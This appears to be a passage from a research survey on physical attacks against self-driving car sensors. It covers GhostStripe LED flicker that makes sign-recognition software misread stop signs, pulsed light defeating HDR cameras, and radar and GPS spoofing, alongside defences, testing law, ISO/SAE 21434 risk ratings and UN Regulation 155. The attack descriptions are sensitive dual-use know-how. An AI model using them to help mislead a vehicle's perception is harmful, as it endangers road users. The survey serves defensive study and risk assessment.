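*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *ACM Transactions on Sensor Networks*) describes GhostStripe, a system designed to keep the misreading stable as a car approached. It lit a sign with coloured LEDs. People saw a normal but slightly brighter sign, while the camera recorded coloured stripes across it.

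The researchers mounted Baidu's reference camera behind the windscreen of a real car and drove towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h, on partly cloudy days. One program found the sign and another identified it. Without the attack, the second program identified every sign in the test correctly. The stripes hardly affected the first program, but they often made the second identify the stop sign as a different sign.

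Stability mattered because a car acts on a series of pictures. If the software reads a sign as "stop", "no entry" and "priority road" in quick succession, a simple check can detect the error. The stripes were hard to keep stable for two reasons. They drift through the picture like the bands in a phone video unless the lamp's flicker matches the camera's timing. The sign also grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches, so stripes that stay in one place in the picture fall on different parts of the sign. A stop sign 75 cm high fills about 94 rows of this camera's picture at 32 m and 300 rows at 10 m.

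Guo and colleagues built two versions of GhostStripe. Both had to track the approaching car, and the more precise one also needed a device fitted inside it, for example by a dishonest garage. The table gives average results when the attacker knew the recognition software in full:

| Method | Frames misread | Frames with the main wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost none | Almost none |
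| Earlier LED method, without stabilisation | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, no access to the car | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe, device in the car | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

The widely quoted success rate of 94% comes from the best run without access to the car. The average is a better guide, and it shows that the wrong answer still changed often. With a device in the car, the main wrong answer was "priority road", which the researchers had chosen and which means the opposite of "stop".

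Both versions worked almost as well when the researchers could run the recognition software but not look inside it. When they used the same stripes on a network they had not designed them for, both versions succeeded less often, especially the one meant to produce a particular wrong answer. Carmakers rarely publish their software, so this last result is the most relevant to production cars.

In a stationary test, the version without a device misled the software in 89.8% of frames with a stop sign, but in only 54.8% with a yield sign, which has a distinctive triangular shape. It never succeeded on the yield sign when the attacker didn't know the network's internal structure. Bright surroundings weakened the stripes, particularly on signs with a reflective coating, and Guo and colleagues expect direct sunlight to be a problem.

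The lamp stands out more at night, but the attack is not necessarily easier, because cameras usually need longer exposures in the dark and these blur the stripes. In the laboratory, with an exposure four times as long as on the road, the researchers could not produce their chosen misreading at any distance, though the software still misread the sign at close range.

The researchers found no clear effect of speed between 10 and 30 km/h, which leaves open what happens at 80 km/h. The conference version, *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), acknowledges that the recognition software was not connected to a driving system. The lamp could also affect only one approaching car at a time, and nobody had studied whether people would find it suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that flicker can mislead sign recognition for several seconds,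 but it does not show that a car would drive past a stop sign.

### Merging pictures of different exposure

A car leaving a tunnel faces a dark road surface and a bright sky at the same time. High dynamic range (HDR) imaging deals with such scenes, often by taking several pictures with different exposure times in quick succession and merging them.

Suppose a sensor can record values up to 1,000. In a long exposure, the tunnel wall reads 400 and the sky exceeds the limit, so it appears plain white. In an exposure one-tenth as long, the wall reads only 40, but the sky reads 900 and clouds become visible. The software takes the wall from the long exposure and the sky from the short one, then multiplies the sky's value by ten to put both on the same scale, giving 400 for the wall and 9,000 for the sky.

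This calculation assumes that the light did not change between the exposures, but an ordinary LED traffic light can break that assumption. If the lamp is on during part of the long exposure, it may exceed that exposure's limit, so the software relies on the short exposure. If the short exposure falls in a dark phase of the lamp, the reading is close to zero, and a lit signal can look unlit.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, tested whether pulsed light could spoil the merged picture deliberately. They compared it with no added light, with steady light of the same measured brightness, and with flashes at random intervals. Seven of their eight cameras were ordinary or hobbyist models, which they tested in a dim room with the lamp 2 m away. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under pulsed light than in the comparison:

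| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro (security camera) | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera, Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |

The security camera reacted as though it were in the dark. It switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the twenty control trials.

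Here, "darker" means darker than a scene lit by a steady lamp. On the security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without added light, 68.2 with steady light and 9.0 with pulsed light, so pulsed light made the picture only about 20% darker than it was with no lamp. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures under pulsed light than with no lamp.

The evidence that HDR merging caused the failures is also indirect, because the manufacturers do not let outsiders see the separate exposures. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera took single exposures, yet 27% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light. It had far fewer extremely dark frames than the two worst cameras, which supports the researchers' explanation but does not prove it.

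### Pulsed light on a driver-assistance camera

The eighth camera was a comma 3X, an add-on device for cars that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot. The researchers parked the car outdoors and placed the lamp 3 m directly in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the image of a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the lamp, and in the worst frame the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign appeared brighter, with glare around them.

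Openpilot's screen normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under pulsed light it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues could not see the software's internal decisions, and they do not claim that it failed to detect the objects or would have steered or braked wrongly. This test also lacked the steady-light comparison used for the other cameras, so ordinary glare from a bright lamp could explain part of the result.

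The test conditions favoured the attack. In simulation, the effect was strongest within a few metres at night, dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and changed the picture's brightness by less than 8% in daylight. On the iPhone, room light of 239 lux, roughly the level of a living room in the evening, almost eliminated the effect. A moving car is within 10 m of a lamp only briefly, so these results are better evidence of a weakness in HDR cameras than of a practical way to blind a moving car's camera.

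### Different shutters and sensors

A global shutter exposes all rows at the same time, so flicker cannot produce stripes. It needs extra storage on the chip, which makes it more expensive, and Guo and colleagues doubt that every manufacturer could adopt it. A global shutter would also not protect HDR merging, because the long and short exposures would still record different moments.

Yan and colleagues proposed exposing the rows of a rolling shutter in random order. If a pulse affects 100 of 1,000 rows, those rows are then scattered over the whole picture, and a traffic light 50 rows high would have about five coloured rows instead of being covered completely. In a simulation, this broke up the band. Another proposal is to start each frame at a random row, so that the band jumps about and covers the traffic light only now and then. Both would require new sensors or sensor electronics, and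 the researchers did not build either.

Carmakers have a reason to adopt flicker-tolerant sensors even without the threat of attacks, because LED signals and signs also flicker. Longer exposures help because they are more likely to include a moment when the lamp is on, but they also blur moving objects. Split-pixel sensors avoid some of this tradeoff by placing a more sensitive and a less sensitive detector side by side, which lets them record bright and dark areas at the same time. Domeke and colleagues do not expect their pulsed light to work in the same way on such sensors, but they did not test any.

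### Comparing exposures, frames, cameras and maps

Software can check exposures for inconsistencies before merging them. Domeke and colleagues built a filter that discards an exposure whose brightness does not fit. In 756 simulated night scenes, it rejected the altered exposure every time and never rejected a normal one. The typical error in the merged picture's brightness fell from 60% to 13%. The researchers altered only the longest of three exposures, so the results are weak evidence of how the filter would perform in other cases, and sudden harmless changes in light could cause false alarms. The filter also took 109 milliseconds per picture, during which a camera at 30 frames a second takes three more.

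Guo and colleagues developed GhostBuster, which detects striped signs by looking for colours that change abruptly from row to row. On their road recordings, it found 95.9% of the striped signs and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the normal ones. A neural network trained on artificial stripes did better on artificial pictures, finding all the striped signs, but found only 73.8% on the road. After detecting stripes, GhostBuster tries to restore the sign's normal appearance, but in about half of the drives the sign-recognition software still misread at least 20% of the frames. Detecting the stripes therefore seems more useful than repairing the picture, since the car can then ignore the unreliable reading or alert the driver.

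Comparing successive frames needs no special knowledge of stripes. A car that reads the same sign 45 times in a second and a half should get nearly the same answer each time. Guo and colleagues tested such a check against GhostStripe:

| GhostStripe version | False alarm rate of the check | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the car | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| No access to the car | 1% | 27.8% |
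| Device in the car | Below 0.2% | 73.3% |
| Device in the car | 5.3% | 30.3% |

The researchers estimated the false alarm rates from artificial sequences of sign pictures, so the rates may differ on real roads. The check is useful against attacks that produce unstable results, but it cannot distinguish a stable wrong result from a correct one.

A second camera with a different lens or exposure can reveal a stable error if the software compares the two, because stripes designed for one camera usually do not work on another. Apollo gives priority to its telephoto camera for traffic lights and uses the wide-angle camera as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera.

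A detailed map can also help a car detect a false camera reading. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction but the camera detects a priority road sign, the car can slow down and proceed cautiously. Maps are expensive to keep up to date, though, and may lack temporary signs at roadworks. They are less useful for traffic lights because they can show where a signal is but not whether it is red.

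## From a sensor error to a driving error: how the attacks are assessed

A phantom object in a car's radar data or a misread sign causes a driving error only if it gets through the software between the sensor and the brakes. Much of that software is designed to tolerate errors, because sensors routinely produce them even without an attack.

### How errors die out or spread

Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed 121 papers and, for each attack, drew a diagram of the steps from the false signal to the vehicle's movement. Two specialists worked separately on each diagram, then settled their differences. The diagrams record expert judgement and contain no probabilities. Fifteen researchers checked diagrams of attacks they knew well. At least 90% rated the diagrams correct or largely correct on each aspect of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how the diagrams handled uncertainty.

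Based on the review's findings, a sensor error usually has to be precise, last over many frames, concern something close to the vehicle, and survive sensor fusion before it changes what the vehicle does.

The duration of an error matters because tracking software requires repeated detections. Suppose a tracker accepts a new object only after detecting it in at least three of five successive frames, and errors in different frames are independent. A real car that the detector finds in 95% of frames passes this test 99.9% of the time. A false detection that appears at random in 5% of frames passes 0.1% of the time, and one that appears in half the frames passes half the time. Hiding a real object also takes a lasting error, because trackers keep following an object through short gaps in detection. In a trajectory-prediction experiment cited in the review, keeping the prediction wrong was much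 harder for six frames than for one.

Weather, lighting and sensor noise make the attacks less precise. So does the attacker's ignorance of the exact sensors and software, a problem some studies avoid by assuming knowledge that an outsider would be unlikely to have. One GPS attack, for example, required the victim's lidar data.

Distance determines how urgently the car must react. A car travelling at 20 m/s that detects a phantom stopped car 200 m ahead needs to brake at only 1 m/s², and it has about ten seconds for later frames to correct the mistake. At 60 m, it must brake at 3.3 m/s². But close errors are harder to produce with light or laser pulses, because a nearby object fills more of the camera's picture and returns more lidar points.

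Some errors also require certain traffic conditions to cause a collision. A car that misses a stop sign breaks a rule, but it hits something only if another road user is crossing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues contrast this with a false obstacle directly ahead, which makes the car stop wherever it is.

Research software often lacks a real system's tolerance for errors. Security researchers commonly connect a published detector, tracker and predictor and treat the result as a self-driving car. Baidu's Apollo also smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting their movement. Earlier studies misled a neural network that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. One published attack depended on a wrong prediction about a parked car, but Apollo would make no prediction for a stationary object.

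*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a study of cars that share sensor data, gives examples of errors that stopped at different stages of the driving software. In one case, the tracker's Kalman filter absorbed a small false shift almost entirely. In another, the error passed through perception and prediction, but the planner kept the same speed because the other car was still far enough ahead to satisfy its safety margins.

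Errors can also spread to other parts of the driving software. Position errors spread furthest because the software uses the car's own position and heading to place every detected object on the map. If the heading is wrong by one degree, an object 60 m ahead appears about 1 m to the side of its true place, even though radar and cameras measured it correctly. Prediction can also enlarge an error. If the software overestimates another car's sideways speed by 0.5 metres per second, that car's predicted position is off by 1.5 m after three seconds.

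### Sensor fusion as a safeguard

Driverless cars usually detect objects by combining data from cameras, radar and lidar, in one of two main ways. In late fusion, separate programs detect objects in each sensor's data, and another program matches the results. In early fusion, the software combines the raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects.

Late fusion matches objects detected separately in each sensor's data. Suppose the camera software draws a box 100 pixels wide around a car, and the lidar software's box, projected onto the camera image, is the same size but 20 pixels further right. The boxes share 80 pixels of width and together cover 120, an overlap of 67%. If the rule requires 50%, the software treats them as one car. A false object in only one sensor's data would have no matching box.

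Early fusion may have no such explicit rule, because a neural network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor. A network that relies mainly on lidar may accept a lidar error even when the camera shows nothing.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that benchmark tests confirm fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder, but fusion does not guarantee protection. In the take-over effect in GPS positioning, for example, fusion favours the wrong source. In the review, 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation were tested against fusion. Many of the other 55 might fail in a car with several sensors, but nobody has checked which.

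Khan and colleagues reached a similar result from a narrower collection of 48 perception studies published from 2019 to 2025. Seven examined attacks on systems with sensor fusion, and several of those altered the data of only one sensor. The researchers argue that the fusion software is itself a target, because an attacker who knows how it settles disagreements between sensors can try to exploit that rule. The warning is reasonable, but so few studies, most of them done under laboratory conditions, do not show that fusion makes a car easier to deceive than relying on a single sensor.

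In the review's table, 16 of the 48 studies recommend fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe. Those 16 are a third of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the review's other figure, that about 75% of the studies offer no defence or only a narrow one.

### Levels of evidence

Each level of testing covers different conditions. Simulation can show that an attack is consistent with the physics modeled in the program. Recorded data add real sensor noise but don't change in response to the car's actions. Bench tests that send the signal through a cable use real electronics but leave out the losses and reflections present in open-air tests. Testing on a moving vehicle adds the problem of keeping the signal on target, and testing on a production car adds the manufacturer's own sensors and software.

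The table places the main studies by how the false signal reached the system, and shows whether anyone tested the effect on driving.

| Level | Study | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Xiao, Zhou and Yan (radar) | Not tested |
| Recorded data | FusionRipper (GPS) | Crashes in a driving simulator |
| Recorded data, then a moving test vehicle with false positions entered in software | *The Ghost Navigator* (GPS) | Vehicle hit the kerb at low speed |
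| Cable on a bench | Komissarov and Wool (radar) | Not tested |
| Open air, stationary sensor | Ordean and Garcia (radar); Kühr and colleagues (camera) | Not tested |
| Open air, stationary sensor | Domeke and colleagues (camera) | Changes on a driver-assistance screen |
| Open air, moving vehicle | Vennam and colleagues, Hunt and colleagues (radar); Sato, Zimmer, Guo and their colleagues (camera) | Not tested |
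| Open air, moving vehicle | Sun and colleagues (radar) | Apollo's driving decisions changed |
| Open air, moving vehicle | Yan and colleagues (camera) | Crashes in a simulator that replayed the errors |
| Production car | Wang and colleagues (camera) | False lights and objects on a Tesla's display |
| Production car | Regulus (GPS) | Tesla slowed and turned off at the wrong place |

Evidence in a lower row of the table is not always stronger. *The Ghost Navigator* moved a real vehicle without using a radio signal, and Ordean and Garcia used a real signal but did not test it on a vehicle. Only the Regulus test used a transmitted signal to change the movement of a production car, and the transmitter was in that car.

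Simulator results also need scrutiny. According to the project page *FusionRipper*, the simulated car drove at 1 metre per second in both crash demonstrations. The team had also switched off the planner's handling of traffic signals and stop signs to get longer uninterrupted drives. The crashes therefore provide little evidence of what would happen to a car at normal speed.

Shen, Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that only 16 of 63 attacks and defences had been tested for their effect on the vehicle's driving, in simulation or with a real vehicle. By contrast, almost all attack studies on drones and speech recognition had tested the complete system. One likely reason for the difference between cars and drones is that crashing a small drone is much cheaper and safer than crashing a car.

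The same team built a test platform and ran a common type of attack on stop sign recognition in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the recognition software alone often contradicted those for the whole driving system, so a detector's failure rate is a poor substitute for a driving test, even as a rough guide.

Real-world tests are also scarce. Khan and colleagues count 15 among the 48 studies they reviewed, and fewer in varied weather. The count depends on what qualifies as a real-world test. Their table lists real-world conditions for FusionRipper, but FusionRipper's own team says it did not test the attack in the real world. They attribute the shortage to the cost of closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars, to simulators that do not model laser light or false echoes realistically, and to research groups that seldom combine expertise in signals, machine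 learning and vehicles.

An affordable way to test a car's response is to skip the spoofed signal and insert the error directly into the data that perception passes to the planner. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes this for false, missing and misplaced objects, regardless of which sensor caused them. A manufacturer can use it to test whether its car brakes sensibly for a phantom object. The test doesn't show whether an attack can cause the error, so it has to be paired with evidence about the sensor.

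### Why success rates cannot be compared

The studies report success rates but differ in what they count as a success and as an attempt. Sato and colleagues counted video frames, Yan and colleagues counted drives in their roadside test, and the FusionRipper team counted starting points in a recording. Vennam and colleagues used "success rate" to mean 100% minus the measurement error.

The same percentage of misread frames can describe different dangers. If software misreads a stop sign in 80% of frames over ten drives, it may have misread every frame in eight drives and none in the other two, or 80% of the frames in each drive. The car could miss the sign eight times in the first case, whereas in the second the correct frames might be enough for it to stop every time.

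Where the errors occur also matters. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 km/h, and its software misreads the sign from 50 m to 15 m away, then reads it correctly. The software is wrong for 70% of the approach, but the car can still stop at the sign by braking gently, at 2.3 m/s².

Researchers also choose their own test conditions, which partly explains why FusionRipper succeeded far less often in another team's test than in its inventors' own. Small samples add uncertainty. The attack by Yan and colleagues worked in 23 of 27 drives (85%), but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate from about two-thirds to 94%.

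A rate also needs to be compared with the rate without the attack. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated traffic in which some vehicles sent false messages to others. Ordinary traffic produced 66 collisions, and traffic with false speed and motion messages produced 105, but the researchers could link only 17 of the 105 to false information. Another run, which combined several attacks, also produced 66 collisions, so the total alone would have suggested that the attacks had no effect, but seven of those collisions were linked to false information.

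Shen, Wang and colleagues conclude that driving results are comparable only if the tests use the same scenario and calculate the measure in the same way. The GPS, radar and camera studies have no such test in common, so ranking them by percentage would be meaningless.

### Testing within the law

In the United States, as in most countries, radio law forbids transmitting on satellite navigation frequencies without authorisation, even to test a car, and selling GPS spoofers is illegal, as the *FusionRipper* page notes. These rules exist because a signal meant for one car can also reach phones, ships, aircraft, and receivers that supply the time to other equipment.

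Researchers have several lawful alternatives to broadcasting false GPS signals. They can enter false positions directly in software, as both teams that studied fused positioning did, but this doesn't test the receiver. They can also connect a signal generator to the receiver by cable, which radiates almost no signal but doesn't test the antenna.

Researchers can test spoofing over the air in a shielded room. Its metal walls keep the false signals in and the genuine satellite signals out, and a lining that absorbs radio waves prevents reflections. Large rooms can hold a car, and rollers under the wheels let it drive on the spot. But the car's cameras and lidar detect only the walls, so such a room is much better for testing a receiver than for testing whether the other sensors would reject a false position.

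Researchers need an outdoor range and official permission to test a complete vehicle on the move. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his team spoofed a small drone helicopter at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in a demonstration for the US Department of Homeland Security. At Jammertest, a field test in Norway, public authorities transmit the interference, and companies and researchers bring their own equipment. Such events are the best way to find out how a fused positioning system reacts to a false signal transmitted over the air, but they last only days, and the organisers choose the roads and signals.

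A driver needs no personal licence for a car's radar because regulators approve the device. An experimental transmitter lacks that approval, so its operator generally needs an experimental licence or a shielded room. Experiments with visible or infrared light need no radio licence. Their main risk is injury, particularly from lasers. A team that alters how a public sign appears to passing cars also endangers other road users, so it should work on a closed road.

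Even with permission, testing these attacks on a real car can be dangerous. The *FusionRipper* paper gives cost, safety and ethics as its reasons for not doing so, and notes that developers of driverless cars also rely heavily on recordings and simulation.

### How manufacturers rate a risk

Manufacturers must decide which attacks to defend against without waiting for perfect experiments. The main international standard for this work, ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, prescribes a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes. The manufacturer identifies what it has to protect, considers how someone could harm it, and rates both the damage and the ease of the attack. The two ratings determine a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5.

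The following rating of a phantom object in a car's radar is illustrative, and another team might judge some of the steps differently.

The analysts first identify the asset, which is the correctness of the radar's object data, and then the damage scenario. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses a suitable scenario, in which a car brakes fully for no reason at high speed and collides with another vehicle. The standard rates impact in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each with four levels from negligible to severe. The safety impact is severe because a motorway collision can kill, and the privacy impact is negligible.

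The analysts then describe the threat, which is a false echo that the radar accepts, and the path from that echo to the brakes. Here they should ask whether the tracker and the camera would stop the error. If the car never brakes hard for an object that only the radar detects, the path is much less feasible, and a test on the actual vehicle can confirm this.

The feasibility rating also has four levels, from very low to high. One common method adds up scores for the time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. Producing a false echo in the 77 GHz band takes specialists and expensive equipment, and the attacker has only the short time in which the target car is within reach. Not knowing the radar's settings is less of an obstacle since MadRadar showed that they can be worked out from the radar's transmissions. Analysts might rate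 the feasibility of this attack as "low".

The last step combines the impact and feasibility ratings into a risk value. In the example matrix in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), severe impact and low feasibility give a value of 3. With the same impact, medium feasibility would give 4 and high feasibility would give 5.

The result also depends on the method, because ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. A simpler method is based only on how close the attacker must get, and attacks that can start from further away are rated as easier. Under this method, a roadside transmitter would typically be classified as an attack from an adjacent position with medium feasibility, so the same phantom would have a risk value of 4. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) applies both methods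 to an example in which a spoofed signal leads to a frontal collision. The first method is better for sensor attacks because their difficulty lies mostly in skill and timing, which the simpler method leaves out.

If several attacks can cause the same error, the standard suggests using the feasibility of the easiest one. For example, a hacker inside the car's network might be able to insert a false object. If that is easier than sending the radar a false echo, a better radar alone would not lower the risk value.

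Finally, the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. If it retains the risk because it assumes the equipment is too expensive for most attackers, it must record that reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can monitor as radio equipment gets cheaper.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

In many countries this assessment is a legal condition for selling cars. UN Regulation No. 155 makes approval of a new vehicle type depend on its cybersecurity, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not take part in the UN approval system, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

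The current text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of a vehicle type exhaustively and take proportionate measures against them. Regulators must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every threat listed in the regulation's annex. They also test a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on risks the assessment rated as high. The manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and whether its measures still work.

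The list includes spoofed satellite navigation messages and interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". To counter spoofed messages, the vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are authentic and intact. For interference, the annex suggests security controls on systems with remote access, which are poorly suited to countering false radar echoes. Elsewhere, it suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data. If a listed measure is unsuitable, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one.

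In January 2023, SAE International asked a UN working group not to list authentication as an example in the entry on satellite navigation until it was widely used, according to SAE International's *UN R155* (2023). The expert from the International Telecommunication Union confirmed that the technology was not yet deployed. The British expert replied that the regulation required no particular technology. SAE's expert agreed, but said the example could become a requirement in practice, and that this had already happened to one supplier. In June 2023 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted an amendment to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing, according to WP.29's *UN R155* (2023). The current text still names satellite messages, although ordinary civilian GPS offers no authentication.

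The carmaker is responsible, even though other companies usually make the radar, camera and receiver. According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. Britain proposed a separate approval for components in April 2026, according to the document list of GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Another British proposal from the same month would revise the entries on spoofed messages, mainly to cover attacks through companies that operate automated vehicles.

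The regulation makes it harder for a manufacturer to overlook sensor attacks, but it sets no minimum performance against them. A manufacturer can get a car approved without publishing how often its radar rejects false echoes. Outsiders therefore depend on independent research and on what companies choose to disclose.

### What companies did after researchers warned them

Security researchers usually tell affected companies about a weakness before publishing it, to give them time to respond. According to UC Irvine, 17 of the 29 companies that the FusionRipper team alerted had replied by August 2020 that they were investigating, and one of the 17 was working on a fix. The team had also heard that a few companies already used some protection against GPS spoofing, which would make the attack harder but not remove the weakness.

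Twelve companies had apparently not replied. A company may have ignored the warning, or it may have used a different design and seen no problem. The researchers said the attack does not apply to Tesla's Autopilot, which uses cameras to keep its lane and leaves the driver in charge.

In an article from early 2021, Junjie Shen, the study's first author, gave the same figures and advised companies to keep safety drivers in their test cars. No later replies from the 29 companies appear to be public, and the company that was working on a fix has not been named. Apollo is the only system outsiders can check, and version 10.0 still had the same positioning filter. Baidu's taxis may still have protection elsewhere, because the published software may differ from what the company runs on the road.
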